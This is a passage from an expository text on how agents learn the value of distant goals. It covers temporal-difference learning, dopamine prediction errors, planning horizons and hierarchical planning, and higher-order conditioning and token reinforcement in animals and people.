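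*The Dopamine Prediction Error* explains how this pattern resembles the error in a learning model. An unexpected drop of juice with a reward of 1 produces an error of 1. Once the cue fully predicts the juice, the error at the juice is 1 − 1 = 0. The cue still arrives without warning, so the error now occurs at the cue.

The errors in the worked example move back in the same way. In the first episode, the only error occurs when the agent gets food. By the fifth, the error is about 0.30 when it gets the job, 0.23 when it gets money and only 0.06 when it gets food. *Manipulating the reliability of target-color information modulates value-driven attentional capture* summarises Schultz's findings that the dopamine response also moved in steps, first from the reward to a cue and then to an earlier cue that predicted the first one.

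Later experiments suggest that dopamine carries more than errors in cached values. *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* describes a study of sensory preconditioning in 14 rats. This procedure reverses the two stages of second-order conditioning. The rats first learned, without reward, that cue A came before cue B and cue C before cue D. They then learned that B predicted reward and D did not. When the experimenters presented A and C again, the rats went to the food cup more during A than during C.

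The basic temporal-difference update gives A no value in this experiment, because B had no value yet when it followed A. But the rats responded as if they had combined what they had learned, that A leads to B and B leads to reward, and the study concludes that dopamine cells signal errors in values inferred this way as well as in cached ones. Cached values could still contribute if the rats replayed A and B in memory after learning that B predicted reward. Gostolupce and colleagues discuss another possibility, that B reminds animals of A during the rewarded stage, so that A becomes directly connected with the reward.

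*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* shows, in six rats, that dopamine can also respond to surprises unrelated to reward. The researchers measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives signals from dopamine cells. As in the previous study, cue A came before cue B and cue C came before cue D, without reward. The responses to B and D shrank as the rats learned the pairs, then recovered when the researchers swapped B and D. All four cues had a value of zero, so an error about value alone would also have been zero. The results don't rule out temporal-difference learning, but they mean that a dopamine response alone doesn't prove that an animal is using cached values.

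### Second-order learning in people

Ben Seymour and colleagues (2004) looked for the same kind of error in people, using pain rather than reward. Volunteers in a brain scanner saw two visual cues in sequence, then felt a stronger or weaker painful stimulus on the hand. The second cue reliably showed how strong the pain would be. The first cue usually predicted which second cue would follow, but on a minority of trials the other one appeared.

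Such trials can separate an error about pain from an error about a prediction of pain. If the first cue suggests weak pain and the second signals strong pain, temporal-difference learning predicts an error at the second cue, before the volunteer has felt anything. The researchers used the model to calculate the error at each moment and searched for brain activity that rose and fell with it. They found such activity in the ventral striatum, a region that includes the nucleus accumbens, and in the anterior insula, which responds to pain among other things.

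The match supports the idea that people can learn from changes in their predictions, but it does not show whether the first cue gained a cached value. *Early Auditory Event Related Potentials Distinguish Higher-Order From First-Order Aversive Conditioning* criticises designs in which both cues and the final outcome occur in the same trial. The volunteers may gradually learn the whole sequence. A test of value transfer would first let one cue gain value, then pair a new cue with it without the pain. The editorial *Higher-Order Conditioning* reports that such demonstrations are relatively rare in people.

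It is also unclear what produced the signal. Brain scanners of this type measure oxygen in the blood, not dopamine. Activity in the striatum rose when the volunteers learned that more pain was coming, while dopamine cells usually fire less when an expected reward fails to arrive. Researchers who search for activity that matches one learning model can also miss other models that fit equally well. Later imaging of people making two choices in a row found that error signals in the striatum reflected planning as well as cached values.

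Some results from animals are hard to explain with temporal-difference learning. In one experiment that Gostolupce and colleagues describe, rats experienced something unpleasant before the first cue instead of after it. The cue therefore didn't predict anything bad and should have had no negative value to pass on, but a second cue paired with it still came to disrupt the rats' drinking, a common sign of fear. Prével and Krebs (2021) review similar findings in *Higher-Order Conditioning With Simultaneous and Backward Conditioned Stimulus* and argue that people and animals learn how events are arranged in time, which would be part of a world model.

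### Why an agent stores values

An agent with a good world model could in principle work out the value of every means from scratch, but this would take a lot of computation. If it has ten options at each step and looks six steps ahead, it has a million sequences to consider. An agent with a cached value for each option only has to compare ten numbers.

Errors also build up quickly in a long plan. If an agent predicts each step correctly 90% of the time, it predicts six steps in a row correctly only about 53% of the time. A cached value avoids this problem because it comes from what actually happened, but an agent needs many experiences to make it accurate.

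Learning the values also takes little computation. Sutton found that temporal-difference methods usually need less memory and less computation at any one time than methods that compare predictions with final outcomes. The simplest version can discard the data from each step as soon as it has made the correction. Rigoli suggests that conditioned reinforcement may have evolved for a similar reason, to simplify decisions.

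An agent can also combine the two methods by planning a few steps ahead and using cached values from there. For example, someone deciding whether to take a training course may foresee that it leads to a job. If having a job has a cached value, they don't have to think ahead to wages or meals.

Daw and colleagues propose that the brain uses whichever method it is more certain about at the time. In a new situation this is usually planning, because an animal needs little experience to learn what each step leads to. With practice, cached values become more reliable than planning. According to Sutton and Barto, this could explain why familiar behaviour becomes habitual.

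### When circumstances change

Sutton and Barto use the example of a rat in a maze to show how slowly a cached value can adjust. The rat has to turn left or right twice. Left then right earns a reward of 4, right then right earns 3, right then left earns 2, and left then left earns nothing. After enough training, a rat that plans and a rat that uses cached values will both go left and then right.

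Suppose an experimenter now puts each rat directly into the box that used to contain the best reward, where it finds a reward of only 1. The rat that plans combines this discovery with its knowledge of the maze, so on its next run it turns right twice and gets 3. The other rat still has a stored value of 4 for turning left at the entrance, because it reached the box without making that turn.

With a learning rate of 0.5 and no discounting, the second rat would make three more trips to the disappointing box. The first trip lowers only the value of the second turn. The next two lower the value of turning left at the entrance, first to 3.25 and then to 2.5, which is less than the 3 stored for turning right. The drop in value moves back one link at a time, as the value of food did in the worked example.

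A planner can also use knowledge it gained before it had any reason to want it. Sutton and Barto describe a 1929 experiment in which some rats explored a maze without food while others always found food at the end. When the first group began to find food too, they quickly caught up with the others. If they had learned only cached values, those values would all have been zero and the earlier exploration would not have helped.

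The planner's advantage depends on its world model being right. Suppose two couriers hear and believe a rumour that their firm has stopped paying wages. The one who plans quits at once, and loses wages if the rumour is false. The one who relies on cached values keeps working, and if the rumour is true, works unpaid until enough missed wages have lowered the cached value of the job.

The two methods also learn from different errors. Gläscher, Daw and colleagues scanned people as they made a series of choices with uncertain results. They distinguished the reward prediction error, which corrects values, from the state prediction error, which occurs when an action leads somewhere the person's world model did not predict. They found signs of the state prediction error in the intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the back of the brain. A courier whose usual route unexpectedly led to a different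 depot of equal value would have a state prediction error but no reward prediction error.

The order in which an animal learns can affect what it stores. Rats first learned that a light meant a shock, and then that a tone came before the light. The experimenters then presented the light alone until the rats stopped fearing it. Gostolupce and colleagues report that the rats still feared the tone. But when rats learned the two associations in the reverse order, losing their fear of the light also reduced their fear of the tone.

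Cached values can explain the difference. If the light is already frightening when the tone first comes before it, the tone can gain a negative value of its own, which remains after the light becomes harmless. If the light is still neutral then, the tone gains no value, and the rat can only learn that the light follows it. Its fear of the tone then depends on whether it currently fears the light. But when an already frightening cue and a new one appear at the same time, or when both are sounds or both are lights, making the frightening cue harmless can also weaken the response to the new one.

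## How deep a chain can go in theory

In theory, a chain of goals has no maximum length, because one can construct a task that requires any number of levels. The limits on real agents come from links that fail, rewards that arrive late, gaps in the agent's knowledge and the time it takes to find a plan.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs, with the largest disc at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the solution has three parts:

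1. Move the n − 1 smaller discs to the spare peg.
2. Move the largest disc to the target peg.
3. Move the n − 1 smaller discs on top of it.

The first and third parts are the same puzzle with one disc fewer, so the player divides them in the same way until only single discs remain. A puzzle with n discs therefore has n levels, from the full stack down to the single disc. Its nesting depth is n − 1, because moving a single disc needs no further division.

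If M(n) is the number of moves for n discs, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. One disc takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and n take 2ⁿ − 1. No shorter solution exists, because the largest disc can't move until all the others are on the spare peg. Twenty discs take 1,048,575 moves. With 64 discs, a player making one move a second would need about 585 billion years.

The puzzle also contains a chain of means and ends. To move the largest disc to the target peg, the player must first get the second largest onto the spare peg, which requires getting the third largest onto the target peg, and so on. With ten discs, the first move of the smallest disc is nine links away from the move of the largest.

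A deep chain doesn't always take so many actions. Suppose some food is in a locked box, the key to that box is in another locked box, and so on through twenty keys, the last of which is lying on a table. The chain has twenty links, but getting the food takes only 41 actions: picking up twenty keys, opening twenty boxes and taking the food.

### Unreliable links and delayed rewards

Even a short list of actions may not be worth starting if any of them can fail. Suppose a goal is n links from a reward R, and starting on it costs c. Each link succeeds with probability p and takes one time step, and γ is the discount factor. All n links succeed with probability pⁿ, and the delay reduces the reward by a factor of γⁿ. The goal is therefore worth starting only if (pγ)ⁿR is greater than c, or equivalently if

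n < ln(R/c) / ln(1/(pγ))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula is an illustration, not a measured law, and a realistic p has to come from observing the agent in question, whether it is a person or a language model. The table below uses a cost of 5 and a discount factor of 0.95.

| Chance that each link succeeds | Most links worth starting for a reward of 100 | Most links worth starting for a reward of 1,000 |
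|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 7 |
| 70% | 7 | 12 |
| 90% | 19 | 33 |
| 99% | 48 | 86 |
| 100% | 58 | 103 |

Better reliability can extend the chain more than a much larger reward. At 70% reliability, making the reward ten times larger adds five links, while raising reliability to 90% adds twelve. The chain is still limited even at perfect reliability, because delay reduces the value of the reward.

The numbers depend heavily on the formula's assumptions, including that the agent cannot repair a failure. If the agent gets one retry at each link and the retry takes no extra time, a 70% chance of success becomes 1 − 0.3² = 91%, and the limit rises from 7 links to 20. If the retry takes an extra time step, the limit is 19. With unlimited retries that each take a time step, the limit is 41.

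The formula also treats the links as independent, but someone who completes a training course may be more likely than average to pass the job interview. Suppose half of all applicants succeed at each link 95% of the time and the other half only 45%. The average is still 70%, but the chance that a random applicant completes seven links is about 35%, compared with 8% if the links were independent. An applicant who doesn't know which group they belong to could reasonably start a chain of 22 links. Dependence can also shorten a chain, for example if paying for the course leaves too little money for a bicycle.

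Another assumption is that only the final reward is worth anything. Links can have value of their own, for instance when training is enjoyable or a job brings company. If each completed link were worth 3 in itself, the agent at 70% reliability would expect a chain of any length to bring it more than its starting cost of 5. But in a very long chain, nearly all of that gain would come from the early links, so the distant reward would hardly explain why the agent started.

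Finally, the formula applies to the decision to start. An agent that refuses a chain of ten links, each 70% reliable, would accept it if someone else had already completed the first three, because only seven would remain. In the same way, a free training course and a borrowed bicycle can make a job worth pursuing.

### Errors in the world model

An agent usually has to estimate from limited experience how reliable each link is and where it leads. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that an agent with an inaccurate world model can do better by looking less far ahead, even if it has unlimited time to compute.

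The task and the agent's planning can have different discount factors. The task's factor, γₑ, determines how good the results really are. The agent plans with γ, which sets an effective planning horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. A γ of 0.9 gives a horizon of about 10 steps, and a γ of 0.99 gives about 100.

An agent that plans with γ = 0 takes the largest immediate reward in every state, so wrong beliefs about what happens afterwards can't mislead it. With a larger γ, those beliefs matter, and many more policies (rules that assign an action to each state) might look best. A world with 10 states and 2 actions has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies. Jiang and colleagues' proof implies that once γ is close enough to 1, at least 256 of them could be optimal, depending on how the world works. With so many candidates and little data, a bad policy can easily look good by chance. For example, a courier who has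 tried a shortcut only twice, both times on a public holiday, might plan a whole day's deliveries around it.

Jiang and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how much an agent loses by planning with a particular γ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ Rₘₐₓ(γₑ − γ) / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + [2Rₘₐₓ / (1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2SAN/δ) / (2m)]

Rₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward, S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, N is the number of policies that could be optimal with that γ, and m is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state. The first term is the loss from being short-sighted, which disappears when γ reaches γₑ. The second is the loss from an inaccurate model, which grows with γ and shrinks with experience. The best γ is therefore usually an intermediate value, and it rises as the agent collects more data.

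The limit is too loose to predict an actual loss. If γₑ is 0.99 and γ is 0.9, the first term alone is 90 times the largest reward, while no policy can lose more than 100 times that reward.

Jiang and colleagues ran experiments in 1,000 random worlds, each with 10 states and 2 actions. In each world, the agent built its model from 5, 10, 20 or 50 random walks of ten steps, then planned with eleven values of the discount factor γ. The researchers evaluated the resulting plans with a γₑ of 0.99. On average, the best γ was between 0.4 and 0.65, a horizon of less than three steps, and it rose with the amount of data in nearly all the worlds.

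Random worlds probably make short horizons look better than they are. Each action led at random to one of five states, so the first choice made little difference after a few moves. In a world where food is ten steps away, an agent with a γ of 0.6 would discount the food to 0.6% of its value and prefer almost any small reward nearby.

A program with an accurate model can have a similar problem if it can't examine enough possible futures. In RockSample, a standard test problem, Jiang and colleagues let a program simulate 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 futures from its current state. A medium search depth earned the most reward in each case, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

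Jiang and colleagues left open whether the number of policies that could be optimal rises gradually with γ or jumps. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that it appears to rise gradually, which makes γ a practical way to adjust how much an agent relies on its model. *POMRL* (2022) found that correct prior knowledge lengthens the best horizon, much as extra data does. An experienced courier who moves to a new city could therefore plan further ahead than a beginner who has spent the same few days there.

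The best horizon can also vary within a task. The method in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) estimates how much the model's errors add up around each state, and plans further ahead where they are small. A courier using it would plan a long route through familiar streets but only the next few turns in an unfamiliar district. The method learned more efficiently than those it was compared with.

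If the model is accurate and the agent has enough time to compute, a short horizon has no such advantage, but it may do little harm. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identified features of a task's rewards and state transitions that limit the loss from planning with a short horizon. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) builds on their analysis with a measure that falls to zero once looking further ahead would not change the agent's policy. For example, someone who can see that a steady job is better than a month of small loans may make the same choice after considering the next ten years.

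Accurate predictions of single steps don't guarantee good long plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model on the TwoRoom task. The version with the best one-step predictions was the worst at reaching distant goals. The paper suggests that the more accurate model may have led the planner to commit to extreme actions. But the versions also differed in how much context they used, and three versions are too few to isolate the effect of accuracy.

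Agents without a world model can also fail with long horizons. In *Reward Tweaking* (2020), the standard learning algorithm TD3 broke down on one task when its effective horizon exceeded 100 steps. The paper proposes learning a modified reward so that an agent with a short horizon still does well in the long run. At a horizon of 100 steps, this raised the average score from about 3,200 to 3,400.

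These horizons are measured in time steps, not in links of the chain. Someone who plans in months can fit training, a job and the first wages into three steps, while three steps of a second each are only enough to open the front door. An agent that treats larger pieces of activity as single steps can therefore fit a longer chain within the same horizon.

### Finding a distant reward by chance

An agent that learns only from its own rewards must find a reward at least once before it can learn to value the steps that lead to it. Suppose the reward is 20 steps away, each step offers two choices, and a wrong choice sends the agent back to the start. An agent choosing at random would make all 20 correct choices about once in 2²⁰ tries, or about once in a million.

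Now suppose the agent has an intermediate goal every five steps and can reliably return to the last one it reached. Each stretch takes 2⁵ = 32 tries on average, so all four take 128. With a goal every ten steps, the agent would need 2,048 tries, and with a goal at every step, it would need only 40.

The agent has to learn these intermediate goals from something other than the undiscovered reward. A trainer could start the agent five steps from the food. Once the agent found the food and the starting point gained value, the trainer could move the start back another five steps, and so on. People can also start from goals they learned elsewhere, such as money, or hear about wages from others.

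The figure of one in a million also assumes that a single mistake ruins the whole attempt. If a wrong choice only moved the agent back one step, or left it in place when it was already at the start, an agent moving at random would reach the reward after 420 moves on average. In many real chains, a mistake undoes little progress. For example, a trained courier who fails an interview doesn't have to take the course again.

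### Plans made in outline

A planner with a good world model doesn't have to find the reward by chance, but it still has to search for a sequence of actions that leads to it. With two options at each step, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible 100-step plans, or about 10³⁰.

Planners can reduce the amount of search by ignoring details at first, which researchers call abstraction. A courier might choose the order of the districts, then the order of the streets within each district, and then which door to try first. Knoblock (1991), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving*, showed that under certain assumptions abstraction can reduce search from exponential in the length of the plan to linear. Montgomery and Durfee (1993), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, set out the derivation and also credit work by Korf from 1987.

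For a plan of 100 steps, the planner could first find an outline of ten steps and then fill in each step with ten actions. This gives eleven problems with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible solutions each, or 11,264 in total.

Longer plans need outlines of outlines. If a planner groups a million actions in tens, the top outline has 10 steps, the next has 100, and the sixth has all 1,000,000. In general, a plan with L actions in groups of k needs log_k(L) levels, so with groups of ten, a plan ten times longer needs only one more level. A courier who performed one action every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need 347 working days to complete a million actions, but the plan would be only six levels deep.

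The logarithm applies to nesting depth, not chain length. Getting the food from the twenty locked boxes takes only 41 actions but involves twenty links.

Group size affects how much the planner has to search. The table shows approximate figures for a plan with a million actions and two options at each step.

| Steps in each group | Levels | Possible solutions to consider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 4 million |
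| 10 | 6 | 114 million |
| 100 | 3 | 10³⁴ |
| 1,000 | 2 | 10³⁰⁴ |

More levels seem better here, but the calculation is for ideal conditions. Montgomery and Durfee list Knoblock's assumptions:

- The number of levels is the logarithm of the plan's length, so longer plans have more levels.
- Each level multiplies the length of the plan by the same number, k.
- All the subproblems are the same size.
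- The planner finds the shortest plan, or at least one whose length stays in proportion to it.
- The planner never has to reconsider an outline, or one subproblem because of another.

Logarithmic growth is therefore one of the assumptions. Knoblock showed that search becomes manageable if the number of levels grows logarithmically, but did not show that every long plan must have that structure.

The Tower of Hanoi meets all five assumptions. The planner makes outlines by ignoring the smallest disc, then the two smallest, and so on. Each disc adds one level and roughly doubles the number of moves, so the number of levels is almost exactly the base-2 logarithm of the number of moves. When Montgomery and Durfee ran a program on the puzzle, its solution time grew exponentially with the size of the problem when it didn't use abstraction, and in proportion to the length of the solution when it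 did.

The saving depends on how the planner would otherwise have searched. In *Abstracting the Tower of Hanoi*, Knoblock (1990) found an exponential reduction compared with breadth-first search, which considers all shorter plans before any longer one. The reduction was smaller compared with depth-first search, which follows one plan until it fails, because depth-first search may find a solution after examining only some of the possibilities.

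Several agents can save further time by working on the subproblems in parallel. Montgomery and Durfee calculate that the time then grows only with the logarithm of the plan's length, provided there are enough agents and they can divide the work quickly. For the plan of a million actions in groups of ten, this would require 100,000 agents, most of them idle most of the time. In a more realistic test, the researchers organised delivery robots that had to avoid colliding into teams and groups of teams. This helped even though the task broke many of the assumptions, but when the researchers relaxed the assumptions further, the extra organisation became a burden.

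### When more levels make planning harder

Dividing a task badly can be worse than not dividing it at all. In *When does Changing Representation Improve Problem-Solving Performance?*, Holte, Zimmer and MacDonald compared two ways of simplifying the Tower of Hanoi. The standard way ignores the smallest disc first, while an unusual one keeps the smaller disc and ignores the larger. They measured work by the number of moves a program examined, averaged over problems that began with all the discs on one peg.

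| Discs | Work without division | Work with the standard division | Work with the unusual division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.8 | 8.7 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 118.8 | 63 | 133 |
| 5 | 361.9 | 142 | 328 |

With up to four discs, the unusual division required more work than searching without any division. With five it required slightly less, but its solutions averaged 29.9 moves, compared with 21.7 for the standard division. Performance depends mainly on how many times longer the plan becomes each time the planner adds detail. Holte and colleagues calculate that, for this puzzle, solutions become exponentially longer than necessary if this factor is above 2, and that dividing the task makes the search harder if it is 3 or more.

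A good division lets the planner add detail without undoing what the outline achieved. *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* (Knoblock, 1994) describes ALPINE, a program that looks for such divisions. In one of its test domains, a robot moves boxes between rooms. ALPINE can leave the doors out of the outline if the robot can open them as needed, but not if the task is to leave a particular door open or closed. Such divisions protect what the outline achieved, but they don't guarantee that the planner can complete the outline.

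An outline that cannot be completed forces the planner to go back and try another. The outline "take the course, then start the job" is useless if the course begins after the firm has stopped hiring. *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving* (Bacchus and Yang, 1992) analyses how the amount of search depends on the chance that the planner can fill in an outline at the next level. Abstraction helps greatly if the chance is very high, because the planner rarely has to go back. It also helps if the chance is very low, because bad outlines fail early. If the chance is intermediate, an outline may not fail until the planner has filled in several levels, so abstraction may not help at all.

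In this middle range, the extra search grows exponentially with the number of levels. Suppose there are five ways to fill in each outline and each has a 50% chance of letting the planner continue. Each additional level then multiplies the search, relative to the ideal case, by about 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so going from six levels to twenty would multiply it by about 370,000. In the plan with a million actions, twenty levels would ideally need only about 4% of the search that six levels need, but that saving is far too small to offset the increase, so the six-level plan would be much easier to find.

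The order in which the planner settles details also matters. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, found that search is usually easier when the chance of success rises towards the lower levels, because the planner then wastes less work on plans that fail near the end. A job seeker would therefore do better to find out whether the courier firm is hiring before comparing bus routes to the training course.

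## How deep chains go in animals and people

The longest chains measured in animals have only a few links. The oldest evidence comes from Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist who trained dogs to salivate at signals for food. He called these learned responses conditioned reflexes and gave each one an order. A signal that comes directly before food or an electric shock produces a first-order reflex, a signal for that signal produces a second-order reflex, and so on. The order therefore measures chain length, although Pavlov's dogs only reacted to the signals and did nothing to obtain them.

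### Pavlov's dogs

Pavlov (1927), in *Conditioned Reflexes*, describes an experiment by his colleague Frolov with a dog that already salivated at the ticking of a metronome, because food had often followed it. Frolov held up a black square for ten seconds, waited fifteen seconds and then ran the metronome for thirty. At first the square had no effect. By its tenth appearance, the dog produced five and a half drops of saliva in the 25 seconds before the metronome started. The square had to disappear at least ten seconds before the metronome began, because a shorter gap produced a quite different result.

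Pavlov's laboratory could train a dog on a chain of two signals for food but could not add a third. With electric shocks, it reached three. Foursikov shocked a dog's front paw and trained it to react to a touch on a hind paw, then to the sound of bubbling water, and then to a tone, using each signal to train the next. With each link, the dog reacted more weakly and took longer to start. Foursikov kept these reflexes going for over a year, but many attempts to add a fourth signal failed.

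So the limit was two links for food and three for shock. In the running example, those limits would reach the job and the training.

Pavlov illustrates these results with single dogs, whose responses were small. In their review *Higher-Order Conditioning*, Honey and Dwyer quote his remark that second-order responses were "in most cases very weak", and add that the responses differed a good deal between individuals.

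A weak response may also mean that the experimenter measured the wrong thing. Navarro, Dwyer and Honey (2025), in *The Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Conditioned Behavior*, trained 64 rats with two levers, one of which came with food. Some rats got the food one second after the lever. By the end, they touched that lever more than the other one but visited the food tray equally often during both. Someone who recorded only the visits would have concluded that these rats had learned nothing about the levers. When the researchers then paired a sound with the lever, the rats' learning again showed up at different places and times. Counting drops of saliva may likewise have missed part of what Pavlov's dogs knew.

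Later researchers have found second-order conditioning in fruit flies, goldfish, pigeons, rats, monkeys and people. According to Gostolupce and colleagues, four pairings of a new signal with a frightening one can be enough, while experiments with food have used 40 pairings in rats and 100 in pigeons. This fits Pavlov's finding that shock supported a longer chain than food did. But the standard experiments use chains of two, so they provide little evidence of how long a chain can get.

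### Why distant signals are weak

Temporal-difference learning suggests one reason Pavlov's chains were so short. In the earlier example of a tone paired with a light, the tone soon stopped gaining value because no food arrived. The table extends that calculation to more links, with the same learning rate and discount factor. An experimenter pairs a square with a metronome whose value is 1, then a bell with the square when the square's value is highest, and finally a lamp with the bell.

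| Signal | Links from food | Highest value without further food | Final value if food always ends the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metronome | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square | 2 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Bell | 3 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Lamp | 4 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

Each link reduces the remaining value by more than half without further food, but by only a tenth if the whole series still ends in food.

This can't be the full explanation, because Foursikov kept reinforcing his dog's reflexes. In the model, regularly giving food after the metronome would restore the metronome's value, and the square's value would recover too. In real animals, mixing the two kinds of trial can instead teach them that the new signal means no food. Gostolupce and colleagues describe a study of fear in rats in which 20 pairings, with the two signals presented together, already worked against second-order conditioning. After 100 pairings, the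 rats had learned that the new signal meant safety. To build a long chain, an experimenter therefore has to pair each new signal often enough to give it value, but not so often that it begins to mean the opposite.

### Signals that animals work for

A dog that salivates at a square may not want to see it. The test is whether an animal will learn a new action to get the signal, as with the rats that worked for a light.

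In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017) taught 15 rats that sound B came before sugar pellets and sound D did not. They then played sound A before B and sound C before D, twelve times each and without food. Finally, they removed the food tray and gave the rats two levers, one that played A for two seconds and one that played C. The rats pressed more for A than for C, and in a similar test they preferred B to D by about the same margin. The rats had learned a new action to get a sound two links from food, so the chain length was 2.

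Another 22 rats went through sensory preconditioning, the procedure described earlier in which the sounds are paired with each other before either is paired with food. These rats learned that A led to B and B to food, and they went to the food tray when they heard A, but they didn't press a lever to hear it. A rat that planned would also have had little reason to press for either sound once the tray was gone. The best explanation for the first group's pressing is therefore that A had gained value directly, when B was already valuable.

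Acting may also help maintain a longer chain. *Dorsal anterior cingulate-brainstem ensemble as a reinforcement meta-learner* (Silvetti, Vassena and colleagues, 2018) simulated a brain circuit that learns values and controls its own supply of dopamine. When the model only received a series of coloured cues, its dopamine response was much weaker at the second order and had almost disappeared at the third. When it had to choose an action after each cue, the response persisted across all three orders. After training, it chose correctly 98% of the time at the choice closest to the reward, 96% at the one before and 77% at the one furthest away.

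The difference arises because the model incurs a penalty for releasing extra dopamine. The extra dopamine is worth the penalty if greater effort leads to better choices, but a passive observer gets the same reward either way, so the model learns not to release it. Silvetti and colleagues predict that artificially raising the dopamine supply would allow longer chains in passive animals too.

They built the simulation to explain why animals can learn long series of actions for a reward, while passive conditioning beyond the second order is, in their words, impossible. "Impossible" is too strong, since Foursikov's dog reacted to a tone three links from a shock. The simulated series also ended in reward, unlike those in the usual second-order experiment, so the model doesn't directly explain Pavlov's difficulty with food.

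### Chained schedules

Longer chains hold up better when the final reward keeps arriving. In a chained schedule, an animal works through several stages, each with its own signal, and gets food only at the end. A pigeon might peck a blue key until it turns green, then until it turns red, then until food appears. Green is worth having because it leads to red, which leads to food, so its chain length is 2. *A Review of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement* (Kelleher and Gollub, 1962) examined the conditions under which these signals become rewarding.

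Even here, the early links are weak. In 1958 experiments, Gollub found that pigeons on a chain with five timed stages paused for long periods in the early stages and sometimes hardly pecked at all. They pecked more in those stages if the key stayed the same colour throughout, although food was just as far away. The first colour apparently discouraged them because it reliably meant that food was a long way off.

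Edmund Fantino's delay reduction hypothesis, which he introduced in 1969, makes this idea precise. It holds that a signal is rewarding to the extent that it brings food closer in time, compared with how long food usually takes. One simple version is

strength = (T − t) / T

where T is the average time from one meal to the next, and t is the time left until food when the signal appears. If five one-minute stages follow each other without a break, T is 5 minutes. The signal for the last stage has a strength of (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8, and the signal for the first has a strength of 0. If there is a five-minute break after every meal, T is 10 minutes, and the strength of the first signal rises to 0.5 even though the chain itself is unchanged.

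So how strongly a distant means attracts someone depends on the alternative. A four-week training course that leads straight to a wage has a strength of 0.92 for someone who would otherwise expect to wait a year for work, but only 0.2 for someone who expects to find work in five weeks anyway.

Researchers can also test whether an early act depends on a later one by removing the later one. *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior* describes an experiment in which animals tended to lick a spout and then press a lever. When the researchers took away the lever, the animals licked less for a while, even though they had more time for it, as one would expect if licking had become the first part of a learned chain.

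### Tokens

Tokens are the closest thing to money in animal research. John Wolfe reported in 1936 that chimpanzees would lift a weighted lever to get poker chips, which they could exchange for grapes at a machine. They worked almost as hard for the chips as for the grapes, and they learned to prefer chips that bought food over chips that bought nothing. In 1937, John Cowles showed that chimpanzees could also learn new tasks with only tokens as the immediate reward.

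A token procedure is much like a chained schedule. Thrailkill (2013) explains in *Token reinforcement and resistance to change* that one rule sets how the animal earns tokens, another when it can exchange them, and a third what it gets for them. Unlike a coloured light, tokens can accumulate and stay with the animal until the exchange.

The chains are usually one or two links long. The chimpanzees' chips were one link from food. *Inhibitory Control, Shifting, and Working Memory Updating Domains form Cognitive Phenotypes* describes a more recent procedure in which non-human primates earned green circles on a screen and received water only when a row of them was full. If the full row counts as a goal of its own, each circle was two links from the water. In *Captive chimpanzee foraging in a social setting*, chimpanzees could exchange the same kind of token for carrots nearby or grapes further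 away. Having two possible uses for a token adds a branch to the chain but doesn't make it longer.

Tokens seem to depend on a continuing connection with what they buy. Hackenberg (2009), in *Token Reinforcement*, reviews earlier tests and finds that learned rewards had weak, short-lived effects when they no longer led to food, and more robust effects when the pairing continued. In a related experiment, Thrailkill had pigeons earn tokens, shown as small boxes on a touchscreen, which they later pecked to get food. The birds earned tokens faster in some periods than in others. When he fed them before some sessions to reduce their motivation, their work declined slightly less in the periods of faster earning. He considers this only weak support for the idea that tokens strengthen behaviour in the way food does.

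People can add a link by exchanging tokens for other tokens. *How a token-based game may elicit the reward prediction error* describes a classroom game in which pupils earn "treasure" cards for solving maths exercises, and groups trade sets of matching cards for higher-ranked animal cards. The treasure cards are at least two links from whatever the pupils finally want. Studies of classroom tokens generally report large benefits, but *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* notes that their methods have serious weaknesses and that only 18 of 96 published articles fully described their procedures. The studies were also designed to change behaviour, and do not establish how many exchanges pupils will tolerate.

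### Many actions, few links

Animals can learn far more actions in a row than the links above suggest. *Relationship between impulsivity, hyperactivity and working memory* describes a task in which a rat has to press one lever at least eight times and then another lever once to get food. This takes at least nine actions, but the only intermediate result is that the second lever starts to work, so the chain length is 1.

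An animal may even learn some sequences as a single action. *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* reports experiments with pigeons and rats in which two responses came to function as one unit, so that a reward strengthened the pair as a whole. With more than two responses, the results were inconsistent. Counting movements can therefore overstate the number of actions that an animal learns separately.

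The main obstacle to learning a long sequence is reaching its end for the first time, as with any distant reward. Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016) analysed how long such learning takes in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*. A simulated animal with ten options at each step needs around 10,000 attempts to learn four actions if every mistake sends it back to the start, but only about 100 steps if it keeps its progress. A squirrel opening a nut often keeps its progress, since it can bite again after a mistake. It may also find a nut that is already cracked and learn the final movement first.

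Trainers can remove most of the difficulty by starting the animal near the reward and moving the start back, or by rewarding the first action alone and gradually requiring more actions. Either way, learning time should grow in proportion to the number of actions. Enquist and colleagues found this pattern in earlier studies in which macaques and pigeons pressed keys in a fixed order. However, the pigeons were close to their limit, since only five of the seven learned a four-key sequence.

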